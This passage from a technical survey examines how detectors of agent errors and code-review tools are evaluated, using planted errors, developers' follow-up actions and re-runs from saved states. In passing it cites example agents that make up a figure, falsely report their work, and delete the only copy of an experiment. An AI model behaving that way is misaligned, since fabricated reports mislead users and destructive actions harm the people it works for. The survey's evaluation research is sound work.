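|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers' list | 94 | 42 | 70% | 45% |
| After judging the unmatched flags | 100 | 48 | 80% | 48% |
| With the estimate from random reading | 130 (106 to 186) | 48 | 80% | 37% (26% to 45%) |

Judging 18 flags took little time and settled the detector's precision, but it moved measured recall away from its true value, as in the 80-label example. Judging flags from several detectors would have added more problems to the list and left fewer unflagged cases, but someone would still have had to sample those cases.

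The capture–recapture estimate, based on the two labellers' lists, put the total at 100 problems. The list reached 100 after the evaluators judged the detector's flags, so if the estimate were right, there would be none left to find. The readers found 3 more in the random sample, so the estimate was too low, probably because the missing problems are hard for both labellers to notice. If the readers had found none in their 200 segments, the two results would have been consistent, but as many as 30 problems could still have been missing.

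Evaluators can tell which of two detectors finds more problems without knowing the total number of problems. Each detector's recall is the number of distinct real problems it flags divided by that same total, so the detector that flags more of them has the higher recall. For this comparison, judging both detectors' flags is a better use of time than reading thousands of segments that neither flagged.

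## Can planted errors, developers' actions or re-runs replace hand labels?

Judging flags and re-reading traces take many hours, and people still miss problems. Some researchers instead get labels by planting errors, checking which review comments developers act on, or restarting failed runs from different points to see where the chance of success fell.

### Planted errors

Someone who plants an error knows where it is and what is wrong, so nobody has to find it first. CriticGPT's training, for example, relied on planted bugs. Recall on planted errors is easy to measure because the list of them is complete, but precision is harder to measure because the list omits errors that were already in the material.

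*When Does a Second Model Help?* has this problem. For the study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. The same Claude model, two Google models and GPT-5.4 reviewed the items in ten setups. Average precision ranged from 21.0% to 35.1%.

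If a reviewer correctly reported a defect that Claude had made while writing the original, the scoring counted it as a false positive, and the study had no independent list of such defects. So the findings counted as false positives, about two-thirds or more of the total, weren't necessarily all wrong. When GPT-5.4 received the original request along with each item, its recall was 38.4% and its precision was 28.6%, which implies about 1.9 matched and 4.8 unmatched findings per item. If one of those 4.8 described a real defect in the original, precision would be about 43%. If two did, it would be about 58%.

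Some of the unmatched findings are probably wrong. A keyword search flagged 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings from the Google and OpenAI models as the result of gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that a tool or feature didn't exist. Nobody checked the rest by hand.

The matching is uncertain too. A finding on the same line as a planted error counts as a match even if it describes a different fault, which can make precision too high. The matching program also looks for keywords from the errors' Korean descriptions, so it may miss correct findings written in English, as many of Claude's were. The study is better evidence of which reviewers find different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Older defects don't affect that comparison, although matching errors could.

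Evaluators could also run each reviewer on the original items. Findings that appear on both versions can't be about the planted errors, so evaluators could set them aside for a person to judge. That person would still be labelling by hand but have far less to read.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*Who&When Pro* applies the idea to agents. It contains 12,326 failed traces, based on tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. To make each one, its pipeline exactly replays the first part of a successful run, introduces an error at one step and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the pipeline keeps only the errors that turn a success into a failure. The planted step counts as the cause because the run succeeded without the error and failed with it. *AgenTracer* (2025) had already used the same principle to make training data. An agent's choices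 are partly random, though, so it might sometimes have failed on the second attempt even without the planted error.

Keeping only the errors that make a run fail discards many others. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in copies of 297 successful traces, and only 35.7% of them made the run fail. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while cutting off part of the context caused it only 0.4% of the time. The agent repaired the other faults or succeeded in spite of them. A benchmark about the causes of failure can leave these faults out, but a detector that lists problems should report at least some of them, as well as any natural mistakes elsewhere in the trace, which have no labels.

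Planting can also leave signs that natural errors lack. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without access to the task or any other step. The classifier picked the planted step in all 311 traces from ALFAgent, an agent in *Who&When Pro* that plays text games. GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, picked it in 58.8%. In one trace, the agent picks up a CD although the task calls for a cellphone. The classifier found this step without seeing the task, even though recognising the mistake should require knowing the task.

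*Who&When Pro* plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, which seems to affect how the agent writes. In ALFAgent's traces, the agent's written reasoning also stops after the planted step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the planted step in 310 of the 311 traces. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the later steps had reasoning too. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the planted step may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to notice, so the classifier may succeed partly by recognizing the mistake itself rather than a side effect of planting.

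The AFTraj benchmark provides a direct comparison, with 108 planted and 55 natural failures in its test set. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each identified the right step in 82 of the 163 failures.

| | Planted failures | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The tie depends on the mix of failures, since GPT-4.1 would lead if more were natural and the classifier would lead if more were planted. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from one other kind of task. But in a larger set of failures from that kind of task, words still improved on simple features, such as a step's position and length, for planted errors but not for natural ones.

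Some evidence also suggests that planted errors are realistic. *Aegis* (2025) measured the distance in average meaning between datasets of failures. Its planted failures were about as far from a real dataset (0.521) as two real datasets were from each other (0.490). But datasets that are close on average can still differ in a small detail that reveals every answer, such as where the reasoning stops.

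Models' rankings on planted errors may carry over to natural errors better than their scores do. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents. GPT-5 identified the root cause in 43% of the planted cases and 70% of the real ones, while GPT-5-mini did so in 19% and 45%. GPT-4o-mini came last on both, at about 10%. Three models and ten incidents are too few to establish that rankings carry over, and the planted and real faults had no categories in common.

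Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for accepting planted faults as evidence. The fault must match a documented kind of failure, and planting it must not leave a shortcut that reveals it. Runs with and without the fault must otherwise look alike, the labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Their first set of planted faults failed because each edit broke a pattern found in every clean run. They redesigned the set to fix this, but the new one still hasn't met all five conditions, and they use neither set as evidence about detectors.

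Planting the fault in the agent's environment may avoid some of these signs. In the faulty-calculator study, for example, the experimenters changed the calculator's output and let the agent respond in its own words.

### Developers' actions

*CodeReviewBench* has a second measure that doesn't need a gold list. It counts a review comment as useful if the developer then changes the code to address it. A language model reads each pull request, lists the review tool's suggestions and the problems the developer fixed afterwards, and matches the two lists. A suggestion with a matching fix is a true positive, a suggestion without one is a false positive, and a fix without a matching suggestion is a false negative.

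The benchmark covers more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools, and new pull requests arrive daily, so it can track changes in the tools. It detected eight sudden shifts in their F1 scores, five of which coincided with updates the tools' makers had announced. A fixed list of 136 issues would show such a shift only after someone reran the tool on it.

In more than half of the pull requests, nobody did anything after the tool's review. About 61% had no later commit and 75% had no later comment from a person. The developer may have read the review and rejected it, or never looked at it. Many repositories have only one contributor, so there may be nobody to discuss a review with. The share of pull requests with human activity ranged from about 32% to 61% between tools. *CodeReviewBench* attributes the difference to how teams use the tools. Those with little activity typically run inside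 automated pipelines of coding agents, so treating inactivity as rejection would penalise them for where they run.

The benchmark applies filters to reduce this problem. Each row of the table adds one filter to those above it.

| Filter | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All merged pull requests with a tool's review | 100% |
| Exclude those opened by bots | 88.6% |
| Keep at most 50 per combination of author, repository and tool | 83.8% |
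| Require a human comment or a commit after the review | 41.3% |
| Optional: require several human contributors to the repository | 20.2% |
| Optional: require a human reviewer other than the author | 9.3% |

The tools' F1 rankings stay similar under all six settings. Dropping the requirement for activity after the review lowers average precision only from 59.6% to 59.2%. However, the requirement removes about half of the pull requests that reach it, yet dropping it added only about 10,600 to the 88,200 already scored. Most of the pull requests without later activity evidently had no score either way, so this check can't show whether the tools' comments on them were any good.

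Even an active developer can ignore a correct comment. The problem may be too minor to fix now, or the developer may fix it in a later pull request, which the benchmark doesn't follow. Someone else may have raised the same concern, and the developer's fix may follow that person's wording so closely that the model doesn't match it to the tool's comment. This could be one reason average precision falls to 55.1% when at least two people besides the author review the code, although these code changes also tend to be more complex.

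Treating only the comments that developers act on as correct can lower measured precision more for one tool than for another. Suppose one tool reports only crashes and another reports only style problems. Each makes 100 comments, 60 of them correct, and developers ignore all the wrong ones. If developers fix 80% of the correctly reported crashes but only 40% of the correctly reported style problems, measured precision is 48% for the first tool and 24% for the second, although both have a true precision of 60%.

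The opposite error occurs when a developer accepts a harmless but pointless suggestion because it is easy to apply, and the measure counts it as useful. The measure also omits any problem that both the tool and the developer overlook, so recall is only the share of fixed problems that the tool reported.

To see whether developers' actions reflect comment quality, the team compared them with the experts' verdicts on 150 comments from 11 tools. The experts found that 60.7% of the comments identified real issues. The tools' ranking by this share had a correlation of 0.69 with their ranking by developers' actions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For 10 of the 11 tools, the experts' share was higher than the measured precision, as it would be if developers ignored some correct comments. The samples were small, though, with 6 to 32 comments per tool.

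The 60.7% also depends on how the team counted the partly accurate comments. The experts called 36 comments accurate and 80 partly accurate. The team counted 55 of those 80 as real issues because the experts explained that a later commit had already fixed the problem. Counting only the accurate comments would give 24%, and counting all the partly accurate ones as well would give 77%.

Those explanations also reveal a weakness in the comparison. The experts saw the later commits, though not the model's verdicts, and the benchmark uses those same commits to decide whether a developer acted. Seeing a fix could have persuaded an expert that the comment was right, which would raise the correlation. Showing the experts only the code that the tool had reviewed would avoid this.

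Precision rankings based on developers' actions correlated at 0.69 with rankings based on the 136 gold issues, though with only 11 tools the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. F1 rankings had almost no correlation (−0.05), because recall means something different when measured against developers' fixes than against the gold issues. Developers' actions can therefore help rank tools by precision, but the resulting percentages shouldn't be read as the share of comments that are correct.

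### Restarting a failed run

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, look for the cause of a failure by experiment. They used agents that fix real software bugs, where tests determine whether a fix works. An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so each task has a success rate. Shen and colleagues restored the exact state of a failed run after step t, let the agent continue many times within its remaining step limit and counted the successes. This estimates

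V(t) = the probability of success when the agent continues after step t

The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses at all the steps add up to that success rate.

In the rainfall example, the chance of a correct note might fall from 80% after step 2 to 10% after step 3, where the agent makes up the March figure. It reaches zero at step 6, when the agent saves the note. The largest drop is at step 3, the step a careful reader would also blame.

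Testing every step thoroughly would take too many runs, so Shen and colleagues first continued the run eight times from each of a series of checkpoints, five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two checkpoints, they tested the steps in between, then continued up to 32 times from each side of the largest drop. They also identified a point of no return, after which the chance of success was below 15% with 95% confidence. In one run, successes fell from 9 of 32 to none after an ordinary file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

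They then compared these measurements with labels for the first mistake in each run. Four OpenAI models labelled all 47 failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and one person with a software background labelled 30 of them. The table leaves out cases where the labeller found no mistake.

| Labeller | Labels | Before the largest drop | At the drop | After it | Labels tested that showed no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
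| Four OpenAI models | 162 | 67 | 7 | 88 | 107 of 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 9 of 12 |
| Human | 23 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 5 of 10 |

The person's labels were mostly too late, and 10 of the 23 came after the point of no return. A wrong idea often becomes visible only when the agent acts on it. About 31% of the OpenAI models' labels were on steps where the agent edited code, compared with only 6% of the largest drops. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit.

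The labelled mistakes may still be real despite these results. Labellers were asked to find the first mistake, and a real mistake may not affect the result. Small drops in success are also hard to detect. With 16 continuations on each side of a label and a success rate near 50%, a true drop of 10 percentage points would look like no drop about a third of the time.

The method often can't identify a single step either. In 30 of the 47 runs, success declined gradually over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. The point of no return is more dependable, and they found one in every run.

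The measurements can help decide when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues estimated that success on the affected tasks would rise from 44% to 57% if runs were restarted once a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. When they made 240 such restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. Restarting at the steps that the OpenAI models labelled would have lowered success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because some of the models also reported mistakes in most of the successful runs.

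That result depends on what counts as a false alarm. Two of the models reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, which would cause many needless restarts if each report triggered one. But a successful run can contain real mistakes, so these reports may be correct if the detector is meant to list problems.

Harmless errors don't change the chance of success, so the method can't find them. It also can't find an error that the agent nearly always repairs, because V already accounts for the likely repair. In the rainfall example, the false claim at step 7 comes after the note is saved, when V is already zero and can't fall further. V also reflects only what the tests check. In an earlier example, the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still completed its task. Its measured chance of success might even have gone up, because the deletion freed the disk space it needed.

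A drop doesn't always indicate a mistake either. The file search that ended one run's chances of success was a reasonable thing to try, and 81% of the steps with the largest drops only read information. A detector that flagged every step with a large drop as an error would mislead developers.

The method also takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, though about 55 of these were only for testing the labels. It works only where success can be tested automatically and the experimenters can restore the environment exactly, which they managed for 70 of the 94 runs they tried. It also needs tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Of the 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 every time and 28 never, and only 21 had success rates in the range that the study used.

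The results apply to a particular agent and step limit, since a stronger agent might recover from a step that ruins a weaker one's chances. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller model and again found that most labels came either after the largest drop or at steps with no drop.

### Which labels each method can supply

No method can supply the labels for all three labelling tasks.

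| | Did the run fail? | Which problems does it contain? | Which step caused the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Supply known failures, if a check confirms them | Recall on the planted kinds of error, but not precision | Yes, for artificial failures |
| Developers' actions | No | A rough precision ranking of code review tools | No |
| Re-runs | No, they need a test that already answers this | No | Yes, or at least a point of no return, if the run can be restored |

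Developers' actions are hard to use outside code review, because nobody normally edits a finished trace. A user might correct the agent's final answer, but that would reveal only the problems the user noticed.

Planted errors can reduce the hand labelling needed to evaluate a detector that lists every problem in a trace, but they can't replace it. Evaluators could plant known errors to measure recall on those kinds of error, then have people judge a random sample of the remaining flags to estimate precision.
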